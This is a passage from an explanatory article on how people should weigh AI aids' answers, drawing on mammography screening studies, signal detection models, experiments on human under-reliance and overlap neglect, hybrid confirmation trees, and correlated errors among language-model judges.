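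The effect of shared errors was also similar. To compare the AI with a typical Stockholm radiologist, we can divide the mammograms that exactly one radiologist flagged equally between the two radiologists. The AI and this typical radiologist then both flagged 800 mammograms, of which 21% showed cancer. If their errors were independent, 60% would have. Of the mammograms that only the AI flagged, 2.2% showed cancer, compared with a predicted 1.8%. Of those that only the radiologist flagged, 0.9% did, compared with a predicted 0.7%.

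The cancer rates among recalled women in the first two rows of the table, 22% for the AI's lone flags and 3.4% for a radiologist's, leave out most of the flags. They make the AI's flags look more than six times as reliable, and Grimm (2025) even titled an article in the same journal *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. But the panel recalled only 4.6% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, presumably those who looked most suspicious. The AI's flags would have been equally good if the panel had recalled all 1,886 women and found no more cancers, or recalled only the 19 with cancer, yet the rate would have been 1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

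Multiplying the recall rate by the cancer rate among recalled women removes this effect. It gives 0.046 × 0.22, or about 1.0%, for the AI and 0.142 × 0.034, or about 0.5%, for the radiologist. The AI's lone flags then look about twice as reliable as the radiologist's, rather than six times. With only 28 cancers, a difference this large could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

The gap per flag is smaller still for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 13% of the women recalled after a lone AI flag had an invasive cancer, compared with about 3% after a lone radiologist's flag. As a share of all lone flags, that works out at about 0.6% for the AI and 0.4% for the radiologist.

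Other studies show how much the panel's decisions affect the cancer rate among recalled women. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for another review after the usual human reading. The table compares these with the mammograms that only the AI flagged in Germany and Stockholm.

| Study | Flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Cancer among recalled | Cancer among flagged |
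|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
| Additional-review study | 1,345 | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Germany | 861 | 17% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of these women as the other two panels did, and the cancer rate among the women it recalled was about a third of the rate in the other two. But in all three panels, about 1% of flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

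An AI that raises fewer alarms can be right about a much larger share of them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German program that alerts radiologists only when it rates a mammogram as highly suspicious and they have read it as normal. Radiologists saw such alerts for 2,233 of 260,739 examinations, and 204 of those women (9%) had cancer. The program also labels the least suspicious examinations as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a panel, and only 20 (0.25%) led to a cancer diagnosis. Because the program labels only the clearest cases, its disagreements with radiologists in both directions are stronger evidence than those in the study by Lehnen and colleagues.

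Counting cancers per flag still leaves out any cancers among women whose flags the panel dismissed. In Stockholm, the panel dismissed 1,800 of the AI's lone flags and 1,595 of the radiologists'. The figures of 1.0% and 0.5% are therefore minimums, and the AI's could be further below the true rate because the panel dismissed more of its flags.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had enough follow-up to count some of these cancers. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 British women whose health over the next 39 months was already known. Google's AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of human readers settled the disputed cases. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed cases that the AI and the first reader had both flagged.

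The pairs overruled the AI's flag for about 2,400 women. Of these, 93 (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within the 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. The original screening had found 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found the remaining 52. With a shorter follow-up, most of these 93 flags would have counted as the AI's mistakes.

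However, the AI had not always highlighted the cancer. Experts had marked the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had highlighted only other areas. If the human readers examined one of those areas, saw healthy tissue and dismissed the flag, they were right about that area, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere.

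## What people do when an aid disagrees with them

In most of the experiments below, people give an accurate aid less weight than they would if they followed the calculation. They also seem to adjust only partly, and in some cases not at all, for evidence that they and the aid share.

### How an aid's answer should shift the evidence a person needs

A doctor checking an X-ray should need less evidence to report a fracture if an aid has reported one, and more if the aid has reported none. Robinson and Sorkin turned this idea into the contingent criterion model in 1985. A criterion is the strength of evidence at which a person switches from "no" to "yes". In the model, the aid answers first, and the person then uses one criterion after a "yes" and another after a "no". According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), the model has become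 the usual account of how people use aids that answer yes or no.

The best criterion depends on how probable the condition is once the aid has answered. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, and the person's evidence is independent of the aid's, the person should say yes when the likelihood ratio of their own evidence is above

[1 − P(present given the aid's answer)] / P(present given the aid's answer)

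Suppose half the wrists are broken, and the aid is right for 90% of the broken wrists and 90% of the intact ones. After it reports a fracture, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so the doctor should call the wrist intact only if the X-ray favours "intact" by more than 9 to 1.

Among the arthritis patients described earlier, of whom 1% have a fracture, the aid's report raises the probability of a fracture only to 11%. The doctor should then report a fracture only if the X-ray findings are nearly 8 times as likely with a fracture as without one. Without the aid, they would have to be 99 times as likely. Even with this much lower threshold, the doctor should still disagree with most of the aid's alarms.

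The next table shows what happens if the doctor shifts the criterion too little. It covers 1,000 wrists, half of them broken, and assumes the doctor's evidence follows the normal curves used earlier. The doctor's first answers would differ from the aid's on 260 wrists.

| Doctor's shift | Overrules the aid | Rightly | Wrongly | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 260 | 80 | 180 | 80.0% |
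| Half the best shift | 118 | 57 | 61 | 89.7% |
| The best shift | 46 | 32 | 14 | 91.8% |
| Always accepts the aid's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

With the best shift, the doctor corrects about a third of the aid's errors and rarely overrules a correct answer. With half that shift, the doctor corrects more errors but also rejects 61 correct answers, and is slightly less accurate than the aid alone.

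### People and a 93% reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested 113 people from an Australian university in three experiments. Participants saw images of random blue and orange dots and had to say which colour was more common. One colour made up 52% of the dots on average. On some trials, participants first saw an aid's answer. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own final answer had been correct.

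In the first experiment, people working alone answered "orange" for 82% of the orange images and 14% of the blue ones, an average accuracy of 84%. With the aid, they answered "orange" for 90% and 10%, an average accuracy of 90%. The aid helped, but people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer it gave. The other two experiments had almost the same result.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven rules for combining two opinions. They measured performance by d′, the distance between a party's average evidence for the two kinds of image, in standard deviations. The aid's d′ was 3. A positive number in the last column means the rule would have done better than people did.

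| Rule | What it does in a disagreement | Rule's d′ minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weighs each party's graded evidence by its quality | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Weighs both parties' graded evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, best settings | Follows the aid unless the person's evidence is strong enough | +0.69 |
| One "yes" is enough | Answers "orange" | +0.46 |
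| Best decides | Follows the more accurate party | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid at random, 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid at random, half the time | −0.27 |

Participants outperformed only the coin flip, and their performance was closest to probability matching. They were probably not using that rule, though, because accepting the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements would have meant leaning towards its answers much more than they did. They shifted their criterion by 0.54 to 0.60 standard deviations, about half the best shift of 1.19. A half-sized shift and probability matching also give similar results in the wrist example. A doctor who makes a half-sized shift is right 89.7% of the time, and one who accepts the aid's answer at random in 90% of disagreements is right 89% of the time.

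The data fit a second explanation equally well, in which each person accepts the aid's answer at random in some fixed share of disagreements, and that share varies widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation because it implies a consistent pattern across people, and because earlier experiments, including the alarm experiment by Elvers and Elrif described at the start, also found shifts that were too small.

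The two explanations imply different chances that the aid is wrong when a person still disagrees with it. Under the criterion model, people hold out when their own evidence is strong. With a half-sized shift, the aid is wrong in 57 of the 118 remaining disagreements (48%), compared with 31% of the original 260. If people gave way at random, it would still be wrong in 31%. The clinical studies described earlier fit the criterion model better, because the AI was wrong in a larger share of the final disagreements than of the first ones.

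In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. This made no measurable difference to how much people benefited from the aid, although it should have helped them decide when to overrule the aid. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments and by 0.55 in the one without the number. People might have done better with even a crude rule, such as accepting the aid's answer when the number was high and otherwise relying on their own judgment.

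Some guidance for using AI resembles probability matching. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues describe a widely accepted standard under which people should rely on an AI about 80% of the time if it is right about 80% of the time. They object that people also need to know which suggestions to accept. The doctor could rely on the wrist aid in exactly 90% of cases by overruling it in 100 randomly chosen disagreements, but would then be right on only 86% of wrists.

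### A model of overlap, awareness and trust

Giving an accurate aid too little weight is a different mistake from counting shared evidence twice. Kong and colleagues include both in their model of cues, the small pieces of information described earlier. The more cues a party has, the more accurate it is. Three numbers then describe how the person and the AI interact:

- Overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.
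- Awareness (α) is the fraction of that overlap the person allows for. Someone with an awareness of 0 treats all the AI's evidence as new.
- Trust (β) multiplies the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence. A trust of 1 means no discount.

The person adds up the log odds implied by each party's evidence, multiplied by a weight, and answers yes if the total is positive. If the AI has q times as many cues as the person, and all cues are equally informative, the weights are

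weight on the person's evidence = (1 − αλq) / (1 − α²λ²q)

weight on the AI's evidence = β(1 − αλ) / (1 − α²λ²q)

When α and β are both 1, these weights match the ideal ones given earlier for graded evidence. For example, if the person and the AI have the same number of cues and share half of them, each should get a weight of 0.67. A person who ignores the overlap gives their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of β.

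Suppose a doctor has ten cues and is right 80% of the time. A weak aid has five cues, four of which the doctor also has. A strong aid has 23 cues, seven of which the doctor also has. The table shows the doctor's accuracy with each aid.

| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Doctor alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Doctor ignores the overlap, trust = 1 | 79.7% | 90.0% |
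| Doctor ignores the overlap, trust = 1/3 | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| Ideal weights | 80.3% | 90.5% |

The weak aid makes a fully trusting doctor less accurate. It has one cue that the doctor lacks, but the doctor also counts four familiar cues twice, which does more harm than the new cue does good. Reducing trust to a third removes the harm completely. For a yes/no answer, only the ratio of the two weights matters, and the ideal ratio of the AI's weight to the person's is

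(1 − λ) / (1 − λq)

With the weak aid, this is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A doctor who ignores the overlap but distrusts the aid by exactly this amount makes the same decisions as one who understands both.

Distrust offsets the neglect of overlap only when the AI is the less accurate party. If the AI has more cues than the person, the ideal ratio is above 1, so a person who ignores the overlap already gives the AI too little weight. With the strong aid, the ideal ratio is about 2.3. Neglecting the overlap lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and reducing trust to a third lowers it by a further 2.9 points. As with shared errors, this is because overlap makes the less accurate party's answer less useful, whichever party that is.

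Kong and colleagues work out when each arrangement is best for a person who ignores the overlap completely. The AI makes the person less accurate, which they call impairment, when

q < (β + 2λ − 2) / β

With full trust and an overlap of 0.8, this happens whenever the aid has fewer than six cues to the doctor's ten. A better aid can then be worse for the doctor. As the aid goes from no cues to two or three, at the same overlap, the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 79.4%, and it recovers only as the aid gains more. At the other extreme, the AI alone is more accurate than the person using it when

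q > [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

For an overlap like the strong aid's, this limit is 2.34 if the doctor fully trusts the aid and 1.55 if trust is a third. The strong aid has 2.3 times as many cues as the doctor, which is just under the first limit but well over the second. A doctor who fully trusts the aid therefore improves its answers slightly, but one whose trust is a third makes them worse.

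The same research group's earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, explains why better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between the AI's evidence and the doctor's. If an AI gathers cues at random from a fixed pool, and the doctor has 40% of that pool, then on average the doctor will already have 40% of the AI's cues, whether it gathers five or 50. Reducing the overlap would require an AI that looks for different evidence. The paper also finds that if people keep ignoring the overlap, a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with a person.

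The earlier paper also shows that an AI can be more useful combined with a person than alone. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and doctors treat anyone whose probability of having it is above 50%. If a positive sign from either the doctor or the AI multiplies the odds by 9, one sign raises the probability to only 32%, which is too low for treatment. Two independent signs raise it to 81%. If the signs overlap, the true probability is lower, and a doctor who assumes they are independent may treat patients who shouldn't be treated.

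### Testing the model on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave a first answer and said how confident they were, saw an AI's response, and then gave a final answer. The AI was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both of which date from 2024 and are far less capable than today's leading models. The researchers excluded cases in which the AI did not recommend a definite answer, which left 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 workers.

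The workers were right 61% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AI's response. They still gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should get under the model. Their estimated trust was 0.285 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.32), and a second estimation method gave 0.254.

GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, while workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, then by the earlier formula GPT-4o would be right nearly five times as often as the worker in disagreements where one of them was right. The workers adopted its answer in only 70% of disagreements.

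To see what better-calibrated trust might achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7%. With Llama, however, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers themselves.

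The researchers suggest that the workers did better with Llama because they could read its response and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. But the rule used each AI's accuracy on the specific question, estimated from up to 50 attempts, while a worker saw only one response. The gain of 2.6 points may therefore overstate what the workers could have gained just by trusting GPT-4o more.

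Workers seem to have responded to the two AIs in much the same way. After accounting for whether the worker's first answer and the AI's recommendation were correct, the researchers detected no difference between the AIs in how often the final answer was right. GPT-4o helped more mostly because it was right more often.

The experiment is less informative about whether workers noticed the evidence they shared with the AI. Under the model, the data rule out the possibility that workers ignored this overlap completely, but one method estimated their awareness of it at about 0.3 and the other at 1, the highest possible value. The methods also gave different answers about which AI overlapped more with the workers. The researchers prefer the more direct estimates, which put the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. With so little overlap, even a worker who ignored it completely would make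 few extra mistakes. The overlap was greatest in mathematics, at about 0.2, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

### Radiologists who move towards the AI without becoming more accurate

Professionals with much more at stake have also given an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. They estimated the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Alongside the X-rays, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program published in 2019.

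The researchers used three designs to make sure their results didn't depend on the order in which radiologists saw the information. Most radiologists read X-rays from different patients under each condition. A second group read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. A third group read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it.

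The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. After seeing its probabilities, radiologists moved their own closer, reducing the average gap by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information to add.

The average concealed two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

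log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × (AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (log odds before seeing it)

A radiologist who updated correctly would give a weight of 1 to both their own evidence and the AI's, counting only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. In the best-fitting model, radiologists instead treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Underweighting alone could not have made the radiologists' decisions worse than their unaided ones. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes a decision only when a full correction would also change it. Neglecting shared information is more harmful because it can move a person in the wrong direction.

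Suppose a lung condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of the condition at 50%, while an AI analyses the same shadow and gives 30%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's lower figure is a reason to think it less worrying, so the radiologist's probability should probably fall. But if the radiologist treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, the probability will rise, because 30% is well above the base rate. It rises to 79% if the AI's answer gets full weight and to 59% with the weight of 0.26, so underweighting the AI makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

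When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, although correct updating would have lowered it. In cases where their way of updating moved them in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's output increased their average error by about four percentage points. In cases where it moved them in the right direction without going too far, seeing the output reduced the error by more than nine points.

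In this experiment, "accuracy" means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. If a participant made the same mistake as those five, it would count as a correct answer. The main results held under several other reference standards, including one limited to cases on which the experts clearly agreed, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

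Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output. But the radiologists varied a lot, and 48% became more accurate with the AI.

People can also underuse an AI because they overrate their own evidence. In Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, compares the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment. The fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure a statement was true, and when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes most of this to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists weighed their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. The fact-checkers could see from a record of past accuracy that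 they had overrated themselves, but the radiologists underweighted the AI even after seeing such a record for it and 50 examples of its output.

### Whether people notice shared evidence

Other experiments have tested more directly whether people adjust for overlap, with mixed results. Elvers and Elrif found that people performed worse with an alarm the more its information overlapped with theirs. Overlapping sources contain less information in total, so performance would fall even if people combined them perfectly, and the result doesn't show that people ignored the overlap.

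A better test compares people's performance with the best possible at each level of overlap. A 2022 human-factors experiment did this with a task in which people judged numbers, with and without an aid. The aid's observations were correlated with the participants' own in one group but not in the other. The contingent criterion model described both groups well. The correlation reduced how much people could gain from the aid, but it had no effect on how efficiently they used it.

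People can adjust for correlation in simple visual tasks. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, Tardiff, Kang and Gold (2025) showed 100 online participants a rapid series of paired stars and asked whether a source on the left or the right of the screen had produced them. The second star in a pair added less information when the two stars' positions were positively correlated and more when they were negatively correlated. The correlation changed from trial to trial without warning.

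If two stars have a correlation of ρ, the ideal weight of their evidence is 1/(1 + ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the weight to 0.63. Participants who ignored the correlation would decide too quickly when it was positive and too slowly when it was negative, but the actual participants made these errors only slightly. Tardiff and colleagues used response times and choices to estimate the correlation each person was acting on, and found that people underestimated the true correlation. On average, people facing a correlation of 0.6 would have acted as if it were about 0.46, which gives a weight of 0.69, much closer to the ideal 0.63 than to the weight of 1 they would have used if they had ignored the correlation.

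This task had no AI aid, and participants could see both pieces of evidence on the screen. A radiologist sees only the AI's conclusion and has to guess which parts of the X-ray it came from. That may be why people adjusted so well for the stars while the radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent. An aid that marked the part of the image it based its answer on might make the overlap easier to notice, but none of these experiments tested that. Moehring and Kong and colleagues suggest instead training the AI to find what people miss.

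### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

People sometimes trust an aid too much. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that this is often base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by the evidence about it while ignoring how common the outcome is. In an example they borrow from Daniel Kahneman, a recruiter predicts from an impressive CV that a manager will stay for three years, without asking how many managers in that field stay that long. Someone using an aid may likewise rely on its answer without considering how common the outcome is.

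In their account, a person should use Bayes' rule to combine the aid's answer with the base rate. The aid flags 90% of broken wrists and 7% of intact ones, which gives the 11% mentioned above for the arthritis patients. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways to get this wrong. A person who assumes a 50% chance of a fracture before the aid answers will get 0.90/0.97, or 93%. A person who confuses the chance of an alarm given a fracture with the chance of a fracture given an alarm will say 90%.

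Either mistake would make a doctor accept hundreds of false alarms. Someone could give an aid's evidence too little weight, as described above, and still overestimate the probability of a rare condition by ignoring the base rate. But the paper is a proposal and includes no experiment measuring how often base-rate neglect causes over-reliance. In the breast-screening studies, panels recalled only 4% to 17% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, so doctors who deal with many false alarms evidently do not treat each alarm as 90% likely to be right.

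Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest an interface that would first ask people for their own estimate of the probability, then show the AI's answer and its error rates, and finally calculate the combined probability. They want it to ask how likely the outcome is rather than how confident the person feels, because in earlier research on base-rate neglect, people who learned that their evidence was unreliable became less confident in their prediction but did not move it towards the base rate.

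The proposed calculation would be correct if the person entered the base rate, or an estimate based on information independent of the aid's. But a doctor who has just looked at the X-ray would probably base the estimate on it. If the interface then multiplied the doctor's odds by the aid's likelihood ratio, it would correct for base-rate neglect but count the X-ray twice, because the aid used it too.

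## Asking for a third opinion

A doctor who disagrees with the wrist aid could ask a second doctor to read the X-ray. Suppose the second doctor is also right 80% of the time and all three err independently. Of the 260 wrists in dispute, the aid is wrong on 80, and the second doctor correctly sides with the first on about 64 of those. The aid is right on the other 180, and the second doctor repeats the first doctor's mistake on 36 of them.

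P(AI wrong, given that both doctors disagree with it) = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64

When the second doctor agrees with the first, the probability that the aid is wrong rises from 0.31 to 0.64. The doctors' shared answer is now more likely to be right than the aid's, although the aid is more accurate than either of them. If the second doctor agrees with the aid instead, the probability that the aid is wrong falls to 16 / (16 + 144), or 0.10.

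Now suppose the two doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 but are still independent of the aid's. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the doctors are both right on 0.64 + 0.08 = 72% of wrists and both wrong on 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. So both doctors are right on 72 of the 100 wrists that the aid gets wrong, and both are wrong on 108 of the 900 that it gets right.

P(AI wrong, given that both doctors disagree with it) = 72 / (72 + 108) = 0.40

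The aid is more likely to be right whichever side this second doctor takes, so someone who only has to choose between the two answers gains nothing by asking.

In odds form, with c_H for the covariance of the doctors' errors, the calculation is

odds that the AI is wrong = [(1 − a) / a] × [h² + c_H] / [(1 − h)² + c_H]

The last factor is 16 when the doctors err independently and 6 when their errors correlate at 0.5. It outweighs the aid only if it exceeds 9, which requires an error correlation below 0.22. Steyvers and colleagues found a latent correlation of about 0.7 between two people. That would give these doctors an error correlation of about 0.46, so 6 may be more realistic than 16.

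If the second doctor agrees with the aid, the probability that the aid is wrong is 0.10 in both calculations. The two doctors are equally accurate, so their opposite answers cancel out and leave the aid's original error rate. Shared errors only make this outcome rarer, at 80 wrists instead of 160.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that uses a third opinion. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without help from the AI, and that answer is final. At least one person therefore always supports the outcome.

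If all three err independently, the tree's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. For the wrists, they add up to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, so the tree is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three doctors. The difference simplifies to 2h(1 − h)(a − h), so the tree is right more often whenever the AI is more accurate than the people. It also needs an average of only 1.26 human judgements per wrist, while the majority vote needs 2.32 even if the third doctor answers only when the first two disagree.

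Improving on the AI alone is harder. The tree rejects the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it, so it helps only if the AI is more likely wrong than right in those cases. If errors are independent and each person is right 80% of the time, this is true for any AI that is right less than 94% of the time.

To model shared errors, Berger and colleagues treat the first person as a leader. The AI and the second person each copy the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. The next table applies their model to the wrists, using error correlations.

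| Correlation between the people | Correlation between the first person and the AI | Majority of three people | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 82.4% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 82.4% | 85.3% | 90.0% |

When people share many errors with each other and few with the AI, the tree does better relative to the human majority but worse relative to the AI alone. It can then beat the majority even with an AI that is less accurate than the people. With an AI that is right 75% of the time and the correlations in the second row, the tree is right 84% of the time and the majority 82.4%. If all errors were independent, the tree would be right 88% of the time and the majority 89.6%.

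The third row is probably too favourable, because in the model the second doctor shares errors with the aid only through the first doctor. If each doctor's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the aid's, and nothing else linked the doctors' errors, the tree would be right 89.6% of the time, slightly less often than the aid alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets by placing the machine's answer between every pair of people who had judged the same case.

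| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

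The tree used between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it was more accurate than even a majority of 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. In five of them, people's decisions correlated more with one another than with the machine's. This favours the tree over the human majority, but it also makes the second person less useful as a check on the machine.

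These gains were measured at the machine threshold that gave the tree its best accuracy, though choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another gave similar results. A hospital could also choose a threshold to balance misses against false alarms. If the machine flagged every case, the tree's answer would be yes whenever either person said yes, and if it flagged none, only when both did.

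### Why a tiebreaker does better than an adviser

Usually, the AI advises a person who has already formed a view, and that person decides what to do with the advice. *Beyond AI advice*, by members of the same group, compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying reviews and judging news headlines. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

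Adding explanations to the advice seldom eliminated the difference in accuracy. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was more accurate in 11, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three in which it was less accurate all came from the exception mentioned earlier, a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time.

The difference between the two arrangements lies in how they settle disagreements. The next table converts the paper's average rates into cases per 1,000.

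| Who was right at first | Cases | Correct after the person saw the advice | Correct after the tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 210 | 71 (34%) | 149 (71%) |
| Only the human | 130 | 104 (80%) | 61 (47%) |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answers, so they avoided bad advice but also missed more than half of the good advice. Tiebreakers accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but they were more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than the first person.

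Accepting the AI's answer every time would also have settled 210 of the 340 disagreements correctly, without a second person. But the tree beat the AI alone in some individual datasets. The rates are averages over very different tasks, so calculations that combine them are approximate.

The table also allows a calculation like the wrist one, but with real data. Overall, the AI was wrong in 130 of 340 disagreements, or 38%. When the tiebreaker sided with the first person, the AI was wrong in about 61 of 122 cases, or 50%, so even with two people against it, the AI was about as likely to be right as wrong. When the tiebreaker sided with the AI, it was wrong in about 32% of cases.

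*Beyond AI advice* explains people's use of advice with signal detection theory, treating good advice as the signal. Two numbers describe each person. Discrimination (d′) measures how well they tell good advice from bad, and bias (c) measures their general reluctance to accept any. If HR is the share of good advice they accept, FAR is the share of bad advice they accept, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

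d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −[z(HR) + z(FAR)] / 2

The average rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people could barely separate good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to accept either. The paper cites both problems as causes. If a tiebreaker's vote for the AI counts as accepting its advice, d′ is about 0.48 and c is about −0.31. On these averages, tiebreakers were hardly better at recognising when the AI was right. They did better mainly because they sided with it more often, perhaps because they had not already committed to the opposite answer.

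Which problem matters more depends on the task. In the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. In a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. There, people who got advice could have matched the tree only by becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.

Tiebreakers also face harder cases than average. In the earlier example with easy and hard wrists, a second doctor who is right on 80% of all wrists would be right on only 71% of the disputed ones. If that doctor agreed with the first, the probability that the aid is wrong would rise only from 0.27 to 0.48, even though the doctors' errors are independent at each level of difficulty. A hospital should therefore measure a tiebreaker's accuracy on disputed cases.

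### A second AI as the tiebreaker

A second AI costs less than a second doctor and may be more accurate. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time, its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first aid's, and the doctor's errors are independent of both. When both aids disagree with the doctor, the probability that the aids are wrong is 44/215, or 0.20. If the aids' errors were independent, it would be 8/170, or 0.05. When the second aid agrees with the doctor against the first, the first aid is wrong with probability 0.80 whether or not the aids' errors are correlated, because the aids are equally accurate and give opposite answers, so the probability depends only on the doctor's accuracy. This happens on 45 wrists per 1,000 if the errors are correlated and 90 if they are independent.

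Correlations this high are common between language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely above the models' average of 92%. On 300 pairs that tested judgements about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

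Choosing a model from another company helps less than you might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read by another method, the share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, and depended more on the models' individual error rates than on their families.

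Asking the same model again is less useful than asking a different one, because its second answer is more likely to share the first answer's error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

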